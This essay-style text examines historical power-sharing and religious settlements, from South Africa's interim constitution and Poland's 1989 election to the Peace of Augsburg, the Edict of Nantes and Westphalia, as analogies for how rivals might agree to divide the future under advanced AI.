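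In France, this insurance worked, though it only partly protected the side that lost power. Charles de Gaulle expected to govern under the 1958 constitution, which let only a few top officials ask the new Constitutional Council to review a law. In 1974 President Giscard d'Estaing, whose own party was small, extended this right to groups of opposition legislators. The Socialists won power in 1981, and the council then restrained their more radical plans, according to Ginsburg and Versteeg in *Models of Constitutional Review*. For example, it blocked a law nationalising banks and large companies until the government improved the compensation for shareholders. The nationalisations then went ahead.

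### Rules that fit a forecast

In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski made a related argument about which constitutions last. When the founders know who is stronger, they write rules that suit the stronger side, and those rules last only as long as its advantage does. When they don't know, each side wants protection in case it turns out to be the weaker one. They therefore limit how much anyone can gain from a single victory, so that later losers, whoever they are, can accept the result. The argument resembles the one about voting rules chosen behind a veil of uncertainty, but it is about whether the rules last, not whether they are fair.

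Poland's constitution of 1921 shows the danger of writing rules around a forecast of who will hold office. Its drafters expected Józef Piłsudski, the country's military leader, to become president, so his opponents made the presidency weak. Piłsudski declined to run and seized power in a coup in 1926.

It is harder to say how well Przeworski's claim holds in general. Only half of constitutions survive for more than nine years, according to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*. *Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018), which covers constitutions adopted under democracy between 1900 and 2015, found that agreements including a wide range of political forces did more for liberal democracy afterwards. The benefit was larger in the early years, when the groups that made the agreement tend to keep roughly their original strength. The study looks at inclusion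 rather than uncertainty about who will hold power, so it tests the claim only indirectly. The timing of the benefit is also a little discouraging, because founders need insurance most after the balance of power has shifted.

### South Africa's five-year guarantee

The National Party, which had imposed apartheid on South Africa, negotiated the end of white rule with the African National Congress (ANC) between 1990 and 1993. It had little doubt that the ANC would win an election in which everyone could vote. But it still controlled the army, the police and the civil service. The ANC could not defeat it by force, and each side could make the country ungovernable for the other.

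The talks broke down in May 1992, partly over how large a majority a final constitution should need and how to break a deadlock if nobody could reach it. Later that year Joe Slovo, a communist leader on the ANC side, proposed that the ANC share power for a fixed period and protect the jobs of existing officials. The interim constitution of 1993 followed much the same plan.

Until 1999, any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in South Africa's National Assembly could claim a proportional share of the cabinet, and a party with 80 seats could also name a deputy president. In the April 1994 election, the ANC won 252 seats, the National Party 82 and the Inkatha Freedom Party 43. Nelson Mandela became president, and the National Party's leader, F. W. de Klerk, became one of two deputy presidents. The National Party had six of the 27 cabinet ministers and Inkatha had three. The liberal Democratic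 Party won seven seats, too few to claim a cabinet post.

The parties also had to agree on how to write a permanent constitution without letting the election winner dictate it. Before the vote, they settled on 34 principles covering matters such as basic rights, independent courts and powers for the provinces. The elected members would then write the text, and a new Constitutional Court would check it against the principles. Nobody could amend the principles in the meantime.

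The text needed the votes of two-thirds of the 490 members of both houses, and the ANC, with 312, was 15 short. This gave the smaller parties only limited protection. A deadlocked assembly could eventually have put a text to a referendum, where 60 percent would have been enough, and the ANC had won nearly 63 percent of the vote in 1994. The principles were a firmer guarantee, because even a text approved by referendum would have had to satisfy the court.

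In September 1996 the court refused to approve the first version of the constitution, finding among other faults that it gave the provinces too little power and made the bill of rights too easy to amend. Although the majority party had an overwhelming democratic mandate, it complied with the ruling of 11 judges whose court was less than two years old. The assembly revised the text, and the court approved it that December.

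The National Party had already left the government. De Klerk announced its withdrawal on 9 May 1996, the day after his party voted for the new constitution, and its ministers left at the end of June, giving up almost three years of guaranteed cabinet seats. The ANC could outvote them there, and the permanent constitution wouldn't require future winners to share power, so the party hoped to do better in open opposition. Instead, its vote share fell from 20 percent in 1994 to 7 percent in 1999, and it soon ceased to exist.

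The National Party was worst protected against losing its position, one of the three risks that Dixon and Ginsburg distinguish. Its protections against the other two worked much better. Officials kept their jobs for years, and people who had committed political crimes could apply for amnesty if they fully disclosed what they had done. In 2021, when the National Party no longer existed, the ANC tried to change the property clause to allow the state to take land without compensation, but it fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed. A later law allows such takings in limited cases.

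A similar problem could arise in a division of the future. If a party accepted 20 percent of the votes on a council running all the galaxies, the other 80 percent might outvote it every time. If it controlled 20 percent of the galaxies instead, it would only need the majority to leave it alone.

South Africa is also weaker support for the insurance theory than it first appears. The ANC was almost certain to win, yet it granted protection to a party that was almost certain to lose. It agreed because the other side could still do great damage, and because it wanted to inherit a working state and economy. The losing party was bargaining with the power it still had. A laboratory or government falling behind in an AI race could do the same, but only while its rival still had something to fear from it or needed its help.

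### Poland's 65 percent

Poland's communist government also negotiated while it was still strong, but unlike the National Party it badly misjudged the vote. In April 1989, after two months of talks, it agreed with the banned trade union Solidarity to hold a partly free election. The communists and their allies were guaranteed 65 percent of the lower house, or 299 of 460 seats. Anyone could compete for the other 161 and for all 100 seats in a new Senate. The two houses together would choose a president with strong powers, whom everyone expected to be General Jaruzelski. Fully free elections would follow in four years.

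This bargain looked safe for the communist side. It needed 281 of the 560 members for a majority of the two houses, and it was guaranteed 299 even if it lost every open contest. It also expected to win some of those contests, since Solidarity had only two months to turn from an illegal union into a campaign organization.

In June, Solidarity won all 161 open seats in the lower house and 99 of the 100 in the Senate. The government had also run 35 of its leading figures unopposed on a national list, where each needed the approval of half the voters. Only two got it, which left 33 of the government's reserved seats empty, with no rule for filling them.

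Solidarity could have insisted on the rules as written, which would have left the government with 266 seats. Instead, it agreed to let the government fill the vacancies in the second round. In July, Jaruzelski became president with one vote more than he needed, after some Solidarity members helped him by spoiling their ballots or staying away. Solidarity had won nearly everything it was allowed to win, but it still gave the losers what they had been promised. It had good reason to, because the losers commanded the army and the police, and Soviet troops were stationed in the country.

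The guarantee failed because two small parties that had followed the communists for forty years changed sides. They held 103 of the 299 guaranteed seats, and after the election they could see which side had a future. In August they allied with Solidarity, which had 161 seats. Together they had a majority of 264, and Tadeusz Mazowiecki became the first non-communist prime minister in the Soviet bloc. Jaruzelski gave up the presidency after little more than a year, and the free parliamentary election took place in 1991 instead of 1993.

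The agreement reserved seats for a coalition on the assumption that it would hold together. When the coalition split, nobody had broken the agreement, but the agreement's largest beneficiary was left with 173 seats and no way to govern. The animal welfarists faced the same danger when their share belonged to an assembly whose members might convert. An agreement to divide the future between a country and its allies, or between an AI developer and its investors, would need to specify what each keeps if they split up.

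Poland fits Przeworski's view that rules built around a particular balance of power don't last once that balance changes. The communists chose fixed numbers that suited their forecast and paid little attention to what would protect them if the forecast was wrong. For example, each Senate district elected two or three members by majority vote, so Solidarity could win almost every seat without a matching share of the vote. Under proportional representation, the government's side would have held a good part of the Senate.

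Open elections eventually did more for the former communists than their reserved seats had. They reorganised as a social democratic party and won the 1993 election. Aleksander Kwaśniewski, who had negotiated for the government in 1989, defeated Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa, in the 1995 presidential election. He signed Poland's current constitution in 1997.

### Why a majority obeys

Court enforcement alone doesn't explain why governments obey constitutions. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, points out that it leaves open why anyone with an army listens to judges. A popular president who thinks a war or an economic rescue is vital could ignore the constitution, and some have, but most don't do so every time it gets in their way.

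This problem arose in Poland in 2015. The governing party, expecting to lose that October's election, chose five judges for the constitutional court in its last weeks in parliament, two of them for seats that would become vacant only after the new parliament met. The winners refused to seat any of the five and chose their own. The court ruled that three of the original choices were valid, but the new government ignored the ruling. *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing* (Versteeg 2026) finds that courts have resisted some attempts of this kind, but sometimes lose their independence when the other branches are determined to take it.

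Levinson traces the problem to James Madison, who helped design the US Constitution. Madison called lists of rights "parchment barriers" because a majority that held the real power could override them. He hoped to protect people indirectly, by giving decisions to officials whose own interests would lead them to defend the constitution. Levinson says this works only if the people with power have reasons to support the rules, and if the arrangement that puts them in power is hard to overturn. Madison never fully explained the second condition.

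Part of the explanation is that sharing is self-enforcing when power keeps changing hands. *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (Przeworski) models elections as a series of coin tosses. The losers accept the result because they expect to win later tosses, and the winners hold the next toss because cancelling it might start a violent conflict. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) explains that rules protecting minorities make such an arrangement easier to sustain. A second chamber or a veto, for example, can keep each group better off inside the agreement than outside it.

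Levinson argues that rules about how to decide are easier to entrench than rules that fix a particular outcome. One plausible reason is that people who lose one vote may win a later one, while a guaranteed outcome always disappoints the same people. Those people have good reason to attack the guarantee because they can't expect it to help them later.

A treaty that gives China half of the galaxies fixes a single outcome, which would disappoint a victorious US for as long as the treaty lasted. Both sides would have more reason to keep a joint institution that made many separate decisions, with each side winning some. This is an argument for sharing control of advanced AI while it is being built, provided neither side can expect to win every vote. Sharing control would do little for parties whose values conflict so sharply that they would rather live apart.

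### A winner with no next election

These arrangements hold because political victories are usually incomplete. The ANC governed South Africa for 30 years, but in 2024 it lost its majority and had to bring its main rival into the cabinet. The Polish party that failed to protect its judges in 2015 led a coalition back into government in 2023. A party with a decisive strategic advantage that it expects to keep forever doesn't have to worry about losing power.

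Election winners also depend on people they have just defeated. The ANC needed white officers to obey orders, officials to keep the state running and investors to stay. Solidarity needed an army under communist command to remain in its barracks. A government whose workforce and army were AI systems might not need anyone's cooperation.

Outsiders can also put pressure on those in power. The European Union withheld billions of euros from Poland during the dispute over its courts, and foreign lenders and governments pressed South Africa to end apartheid. If one party controlled most of the world's resources, no outsider could safely punish it, and if it controlled most of the reachable universe, there would be no outsiders.

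So the record of constitutions is better evidence about whether rivals would sign an early division than about whether it would be enforced. Politicians do secure protection against losing, even when it would leave them somewhat worse off if they won, and they seem more willing to do so when no party dominates. The parties to a division could also follow South Africa's method of agreeing on principles before the contest and details afterwards. This would suit rivals who don't yet know what galaxies are useful for. They might agree now that the loser keeps a secure territory and that nobody may torture minds in it, and settle the borders later.

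The parties to such an agreement would still need something like South Africa's Constitutional Court. Its 11 judges could send the draft constitution back in 1996 because the ANC had more to lose from defying them than from rewriting a few clauses. To do the same to a party that had won, a court would have to control its own forces or the AI systems the winner relied on.

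## Religious peace between faiths that could not defeat each other

For more than a century after the Reformation, Catholics and Protestants divided land, church property and rights of worship, though each side claimed the whole truth. Most rulers believed that God required them to suppress false religion. A Catholic prince who let Lutherans keep a duchy was giving up souls as well as land, much as Tomasik's animal welfarists would abandon animals if they let the deep ecologists keep a galaxy. These settlements give some idea of whether parties with opposed ultimate aims can keep to a division once one of them becomes stronger.

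### Augsburg and its disputed clause

By 1555, Catholics and Lutherans in the Holy Roman Empire, a union of hundreds of mostly German territories, had each won a war, but neither had imposed its faith on the other. Emperor Charles V, a Catholic, defeated the leading Lutheran princes in 1547 and tried to reverse many of their reforms. Five years later, another group of princes, allied with France, forced him to back down and guarantee Lutheran worship. The Empire's rulers then negotiated at Augsburg under his brother Ferdinand. The University of Oregon's *Resolution of the Imperial Diet of Augsburg, 1555*, a translation of the text they adopted, records their complaint that thirty years of earlier agreements had failed and left them more suspicious of one another. The rulers put off deciding which faith was right and agreed on terms for living apart.

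Each prince could choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his territory. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave. Princes were not allowed to entice one another's subjects to change religion, and cities where Catholics and Lutherans both already worshipped had to keep allowing both faiths. Calvinists and members of other churches got no protection.

Under these terms, one conversion could move a whole territory from one side to the other. The most valuable of these territories were the lands that bishops governed as princes. Ferdinand decreed that a bishop who left the Catholic Church had to give up his office and lands to a Catholic successor. In the decree, reproduced in GHDI's *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, he stated that the two sides had failed to agree on this point and that he was acting on the emperor's authority. He also assured Protestant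 nobles and towns under Catholic bishops that they could keep their form of worship. According to *Augsburg, Religious Peace of (1555)*, the Protestants never formally recognised the rule about bishops, and the Catholics never recognised the assurance.

Both sides promised to keep looking for a peaceful way to reunite the Church, and agreed that the peace would stay in force even if they never found one. Each could therefore sign without admitting that the other faith was permanent, and a failed church council wouldn't restart the war. Rivals dividing the future could likewise fix their shares now while each keeps hoping that the other will come to agree with it after reflection.

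The Empire had a supreme court to hear complaints, but military force mattered more in disputes over bishoprics. The Archbishop of Cologne became a Protestant in the 1580s and tried to keep his lands. He was one of the seven electors who chose the emperor, and three of the others were already Protestants, so he would have given Protestants a majority. Bavarian and Spanish troops drove him out. In the north, where Protestants were stronger, they took over several bishoprics and kept them. The peace still prevented a general religious war in Germany for more than sixty years.

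### A winner reinterprets the bargain

That war began in 1618. By early 1629, Emperor Ferdinand II, the grandson of the Ferdinand who had negotiated at Augsburg, had beaten the German Protestants and their Danish ally. He then issued the Edict of Restitution, translated in GHDI's *The Catholic Triumph*, in which he claimed to be enforcing the old peace, though he could have declared it void. He ordered Protestants to return all the church property they had taken since 1552, including more than a dozen bishops' territories and some 500 monasteries.

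The Protestants argued that the rule about bishops didn't bind them, because they had never consented to it and had often protested. Ferdinand II replied that all the Empire's rulers had sworn to keep every clause of the peace. Both arguments had some basis in the text. Ferdinand I had imposed the rule because the sides disagreed, but everyone had then promised to keep the peace as a whole. A neutral court might have found the case difficult, but Ferdinand II decided it himself, without consulting the Empire's assembly, and sent commissioners to collect the property.

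A winner who wants to seem honest may therefore start by exploiting whatever the treaty left unclear. For example, if the US and China agreed to divide all galaxies "in use", a victorious US could accept the treaty and still argue that China's galaxies weren't in use. The negotiators at Augsburg left the bishops' lands unsettled because they would probably have had no peace otherwise, and the gap did little damage while the two sides were evenly matched.

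Ferdinand's commissioners recovered some of the property, but the edict also alarmed Catholic princes, who didn't want an emperor strong enough to impose such an edict alone. In 1630 the electors made him dismiss Wallenstein, his most successful general, and that summer a Swedish army landed on the Baltic coast. Austria-Forum's *Restitutionsedikt* names the conflict over the edict as the reason the Swedish king entered the war. By 1635 Ferdinand had agreed to suspend the edict for forty years. He never had a decisive strategic advantage, because even after he had beaten everyone who was fighting him, others could still join the war.

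### Warsaw, before the election

The nobles of Poland-Lithuania made their religious peace without a religious war and before they knew who would rule them. Their king had died without an heir in 1572, and they were about to elect a new one. A leading candidate was the French prince Henry of Valois. According to the website Polish History, his accusers said he had taken a direct part in the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of French Protestants in August 1572. In January 1573, nobles of different faiths formed what became known as the Warsaw Confederation. As quoted in Free Speech History's *1573*, they promised "for ourselves and our successors forever" to keep the peace with one another and not to shed blood, seize property, imprison or banish anyone over religion.

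No faith looked likely to dominate the nobility soon. Kriegseisen's *Between Intolerance and Persecution* (1996) notes that by about 1570 it was clear that no Protestant church would gain a decisive lead, and doubtful whether Protestants could keep the rights they had. Most Catholic nobles supported the Confederation more or less openly, though nearly all the bishops protested. TVP Weekly's *The Warsaw Confederation or ill-timed tolerance* emphasises the nobles' motive to avoid religious feuds, which would have divided them just as they were trying to limit the power of their kings.

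To enforce the promise, the nobles made each new king swear to it. Henry swore in Paris after his election, then tried to avoid repeating the oath at his coronation in Kraków. *Impietas Gravissima* (Gregorowicz, 2023) describes how papal envoys worked with Polish bishops to have him crowned under the old oath, which didn't mention religious peace. Jan Firlej, a leading Protestant official, noticed in time and warned that the nobility would not recognise the coronation. Henry added the missing words, and a bishop then got him to add that the rights of the Church remained intact.

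Polish kings ruled for life, so Protestants could repeat Firlej's threat whenever a king died. They could do this without an army as long as the next king needed their votes. In 1587, influential Catholics told the Pope's envoy that they too opposed the oath but thought fighting it was hopeless, because the Protestants would never accept a Catholic king who refused to swear it.

Several provinces, including Kraków, didn't join the agreement in January, so its supporters had to present it again at the election, according to *Konfederacja generalna warszawska*. *Nietolerancyjna konfederacja warszawska* disputes the agreement's reputation for exceptional tolerance, partly because fear after the French massacre helps explain why the nobles adopted it.

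The settlement then weakened slowly as the number of Protestants shrank. Poland-Lithuania had about 570 Protestant communities at the end of the sixteenth century, but only some 60 churches and schools survived until full toleration returned in the 1770s. Kriegseisen points out that the number of churches began to fall in the early seventeenth century, when nobody was persecuting Protestants. Kings could favour Catholics when appointing officials, and Jesuit schools attracted many nobles' sons. After wars with Lutheran Sweden and Orthodox Russia, Catholics came to see religious minorities as disloyal. Parliament expelled Christians who rejected the Trinity in 1658, banned conversion from Catholicism in 1668, forbade new Protestant churches in 1717 and barred Protestant nobles from state office in 1733.

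Johann Crell, whose church parliament expelled in 1658, had argued in a 1637 pamphlet that religious freedom needed a public law and couldn't depend on social custom (Quatrini, 2023, *Tolerance, Society, and Sovereignty*). But other Protestants lost most of their rights despite having legal guarantees, including an oath that kings continued to swear. The oath had protected them because many voters would refuse a king who broke it, but by 1718 parliament had only one Protestant deputy, and he couldn't prevent his own expulsion.

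Parliament restored most of these rights in 1768, after Russia made the treatment of religious minorities a pretext for intervening. Four years later, Russia, Prussia and Austria began to divide the country among themselves. *Czynniki wyznaniowe w rozbiorach Rzeczypospolitej* (Butterwick, 2024) opens with a speech from 1791, in which a deputy told parliament that the state had suffered many defeats because it forgot the old words about peace among people of different faiths.

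### What French Protestants kept without their fortresses

French Catholics and French Protestants, who were called Huguenots, fought eight wars between 1562 and 1598. Kriegseisen (2013), in *Toleration, or Church–State Relations?*, cites an estimate that the wars killed about 270 of every 100,000 inhabitants each year between 1560 and 1580. The Huguenots were less than a tenth of the population, but they had capable commanders and well-defended towns. Henry IV, who had led them before he became a Catholic, ended the wars with the Edict of Nantes.

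Catholicism remained the official religion. Huguenots could worship in listed places, hold public office and take disputes to special courts with judges from both faiths. In separate documents, the king let them keep about 150 fortified places for eight years and helped pay for the garrisons. The fortresses would protect them if he or a successor broke his word.

The crown extended the eight-year term but took the fortresses back after new revolts in the 1620s. A peace in 1622 left the Huguenots with two major strongholds, La Rochelle and Montauban. Royal troops starved La Rochelle into surrender in 1628. The next year, Louis XIII and his minister Richelieu demanded all the remaining fortresses and ended the Huguenots' political privileges, but let them keep worshipping.

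The Huguenots then kept their freedom of worship for another 56 years, although they could no longer defend it. A winner who cared only about resources and had no remaining rivals would have withdrawn it at once. But the French crown was still competing with the Catholic Habsburgs, who ruled Spain and Austria, and it needed Protestant allies abroad. It also gained little from persecuting loyal taxpayers, and it gave up much less by tolerating their worship than by tolerating their fortresses. Ferdinand II, who issued his edict in the same year, demanded far more from his defeated opponents and soon had to fight new ones.

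Louis XIV eventually decided that he didn't need to keep the promise. He restricted Protestant worship and employment, and from 1681 his officials lodged soldiers in Protestant homes until the owners converted. In October 1685 he revoked the Edict of Nantes, which his grandfather had declared perpetual and irrevocable. Like Ferdinand, he didn't admit to breaking a promise. He said the edict no longer served any purpose because most Huguenots had become Catholics, but this excuse depended on conversions he had forced. Perhaps 200,000 Huguenots fled abroad.

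### Westphalia's fixed year

The war that began in 1618 killed between 4.5 and 8 million people. The Catholics came close to winning it in 1629, and the Swedes won a series of victories soon afterwards. By 1648 neither side expected to win outright, and they made peace in the region of Westphalia.

The negotiators chose 1 January 1624 as a reference date. In most of the Empire, each faith could reclaim the church property it had held on that date and resume public worship where it had practised it then. The Protestants had wanted a date in 1618, before their defeats, and the Catholics one in 1630, after their victories. Because the date was in the past, it cancelled some of the gains from the latest campaigns, and neither side could improve its share by seizing more property before signing. The settlement also gave Calvinists the same protection as Lutherans.

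The fixed year also changed who owned a share. Under the Peace of Augsburg, the share had belonged to the ruler, who could change his territory's religion when he converted. After 1648 a ruler could change his own faith but not his subjects' churches, which removed most of the reward for converting a prince. When the Elector of Saxony became a Catholic in 1697 to become king of Poland, Saxony remained Lutheran and even went on leading the Protestant group in the Empire's assembly. The fixed year worked much like the rule that ties the welfarists' stars to their founding doctrine, and it had a similar drawback, because a congregation that grew after 1624 had no automatic right to more churches.

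Catholics had more votes in the assembly, so the treaty protected Protestants from being outvoted on religious matters. Catholic and Protestant members could meet and vote separately on these matters, and a decision then required both groups to agree. A party with 20 percent of the votes on a council running the galaxies would want a similar right.

France and Sweden guaranteed the treaty, but the princes also enforced it themselves. In 1719 the Catholic ruler of the Palatinate seized the Calvinists' main church in Heidelberg and banned their catechism. Prussia and other Protestant states closed Catholic churches in their own lands, and the ruler gave way within about a year. Each side could hurt the other without starting a war, as in the repeated model of sharing.

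The settlement lasted until 1803, longer than any of the others, but it didn't cover everyone. The Habsburgs refused to apply the reference year in Bohemia and most of Austria, where they had crushed the Protestants in the 1620s. The losers kept a share where they or their allies could still fight, but got very little where they had been completely defeated.

### Whether a promise to a heretic binds

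Even a believer who valued honesty could doubt that these promises were binding. The famous precedent was the Czech reformer Jan Hus. Sigismund, heir to the Bohemian crown and later emperor, promised him safe conduct to a church council at Constance, according to a history published by CCEL. The council imprisoned and condemned Hus, and he died at the stake in 1415. Hus's enemies argued that nobody should keep faith with heretics, even those who held a safe conduct from a king. This argument appears in a strongly Protestant account from EGW Writings, but the suspicion it describes was common and lasted for centuries.

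One argument for breaking such promises was that nobody can bind themselves to do wrong. If heresy destroys souls, a ruler who promises to leave heretics alone has promised to allow a great evil, and the promise is void. Another argument was that a king could promise not to use his own courts against Hus, but had no power to give up the Church's right to judge Hus.

Rome made a more legal case against the Warsaw Confederation. In 1587 the Pope's secretary of state, Cardinal Montalto, wrote that it was a private act with no public force, because the clergy and many lay Catholics had never consented. He added that it contradicted older laws against heresy, which the nobles had sworn to uphold for themselves and their successors. An earlier envoy, Vincenzo Lauro, had suggested a way for the king to swear without being bound. The king could promise "peace" among people of different faiths and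 later explain that he had only meant to prevent civil war, not to let heresy spread.

Many Catholics disagreed. The theologians Johannes Molanus and Martin Becanus wrote books defending promises to heretics. They argued that the duty to keep promises comes from natural law, which covers everyone, and that Augustine had taught that it extends even to an enemy in war. They also denied that a promise of toleration is a promise to do wrong, because a ruler may put up with one evil to prevent a greater one, such as civil war. In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, a Protestant, added that treaties bind even those who signed out of fear of defeat, because otherwise nobody could end a war by agreement.

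The defenders had the better case, at least for rulers who gained years of peace from their promises. But the defenders' lesser-evil argument works only while breaking the promise would be worse than keeping it. A ruler who could suppress heresy without risking war would need another reason to keep his word, and natural law provided one only if the duty to keep faith could outweigh the duty to save souls. Victorious welfarists would likewise have to choose between keeping their promise and protecting the animals.

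Even being suspected of thinking this way could hurt a party. John Locke, in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), refused to extend toleration to people who taught that they needn't keep promises to heretics. A party that agrees to divide the future early could reassure its rivals by having its own moral authorities declare in advance that it must keep its promise even if it wins. The negotiators at Westphalia couldn't get such a declaration from Rome, so they wrote into the treaty that no church law or protest could invalidate it. Pope Innocent X declared the religious terms void anyway, but the Catholic princes kept them.

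### Concessions that money cannot buy

The bargaining calculations in earlier sections assume that enough resources can compensate a party for any concession. Psychologists have found that people often reject such compensation when a value is sacred to them. Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could either save a boy's life with a $1 million transplant or spend the money on other hospital needs. People were outraged if the administrator let the boy die. They also thought less of an administrator who saved him after long thought than of one who did so at once, because even considering the price seemed wrong. When the administrator instead had to choose which of two dying boys to save, people thought better of one who took a long time to decide.

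Tetlock called trading something sacred for something ordinary a taboo trade-off, and choosing between two sacred things a tragic one. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested the difference by surveying 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each person was randomly given one of three hypothetical peace deals. The basic deal required the person's own side to give up something many of its members held sacred, such as the settlers' claim to the West Bank. The second added a material benefit. In the third, the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

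About 46 percent of the settlers said that giving up any of the land was never permissible, however great the benefit. Among people with such absolute views, the material benefit increased support for violent opposition to the deal, and the other side's sacrifice reduced it. The treaties were hypothetical, and people may react differently to a real one. *What Sustains Wars* draws a similar conclusion from related research, warning that trying to buy off committed fighters could backfire.

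The religious settlements fit this pattern fairly well. At Augsburg, each side made nearly the same promise to leave the other's faith alone, so neither appeared to have traded away its own. The negotiators at Westphalia paid the Swedish army five million thalers to go home, but they settled disputes over worship with a rule that applied to both sides.

Money sometimes worked on leaders. By his minister Sully's count, Henry IV spent more than 30 million livres winning over the Catholic nobles who had fought him. Values can also become more sacred during a conflict. *Cultural evolution in adaptive management of grassroots activism in BC, Canada* summarises Atran's view that this happens when a value marks people's identity, they identify strongly with their group, and they think the group is under threat. A race for control of the future could easily create all three conditions, which is another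 reason to negotiate early.

If the ecologists offered the welfarists extra galaxies in return for accepting wild animal suffering in the rest, the welfarists might take it as an insult. They might respond better if the ecologists gave up something they themselves held sacred, such as the freedom to create predators on new worlds.

### From truce to principle

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls distinguished a modus vivendi, or truce, from an overlapping consensus. Parties keep a truce because it serves their interests under the present balance of power. In an overlapping consensus, each party endorses the terms for its own moral reasons, so it would keep them even if it became dominant. Rawls thought toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century was only a truce, because both believed that rulers should uphold the true religion and repress heresy.

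He also described how a truce might develop into something better. People first accept its terms reluctantly. Most of them haven't worked out exactly how their faith bears on politics, so they can come to value the terms without feeling they have betrayed their faith. When their faith and the terms later conflict, some will adjust their beliefs instead of abandoning the terms, and their children may grow up thinking the terms are right.

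Ferdinand II and Louis XIV both failed Rawls's test. The French case is more discouraging, because by 1685 two generations of Catholics had lived beside unarmed Protestants, and most still approved of the revocation. Poland is harder to classify. Many Catholic nobles in 1573 had a principled reason to support the Confederation, but the principle was the freedom of nobles. It protected Protestants only while Catholics saw them as fellow nobles first, and it stopped protecting them when invasions made them look like allies of the enemy. Germany hardly tests the theory before the late eighteenth century, because neither side became strong enough to break the settlement safely.

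Later events are better evidence of change. In 1781 Emperor Joseph II allowed Protestants in his Austrian lands to worship privately, though the Peace of Westphalia didn't require it and they couldn't force him to. In 1787 Louis XVI gave French Protestants civil status and legal marriages. In 1965, 410 years after the Peace of Augsburg, the Catholic Church declared at the Second Vatican Council that every person has a right to religious freedom, so Catholics could now defend toleration on Catholic grounds.

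So a truce can turn into a principled settlement, but these cases don't show that the truce caused the change. Enlightenment philosophy, the growing power of states and the Church's loss of political influence may have mattered more. In France, the truce collapsed a century before the rulers changed their minds. A division of the future might need something else to sustain it for several centuries while its parties learned to value it. AI systems trained never to change their aims might not learn to value it.

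### Ignorance or exhaustion

Rivals may settle because they don't know who will win and each wants protection in case it loses. They may also settle because they have fought long enough to learn that neither can win without unbearable losses, and they want the war to end. The case for dividing the future early relies mostly on the first motive, but most of these settlements came from the second.

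The Edict of Nantes followed 36 years of war, and by 1598 everyone knew that Catholics outnumbered Huguenots. The Huguenots got good terms because they could still make France ungovernable, as the National Party could in South Africa. The Peace of Westphalia followed 30 years of war. Its rule about conversions protected both sides against changes neither could predict, but they negotiated because they were exhausted.

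The Peace of Augsburg arose from both stalemate and uncertainty. Two wars had eliminated neither faith, and nobody could tell in 1555 whether Protestantism would keep spreading or the Church would reunite. Each side could hope to gain ground over time, which made a temporary peace easier to accept.

Only the Warsaw Confederation belongs fairly clearly to the first kind. Its signatories acted nearly four months before the election, with French, Austrian, Swedish and Russian candidates expected, and they had seen in France what a hostile king might do. Even they were only partly ignorant of the outcome, because a Catholic king was the most likely result, but they didn't know which one they would get or how he would treat them.

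Catholics and Protestants in France and Germany could make peace when they were exhausted because both sides had survived their defeats. If one party can win a race permanently at the first attempt, the losers will have no later chance to make peace.
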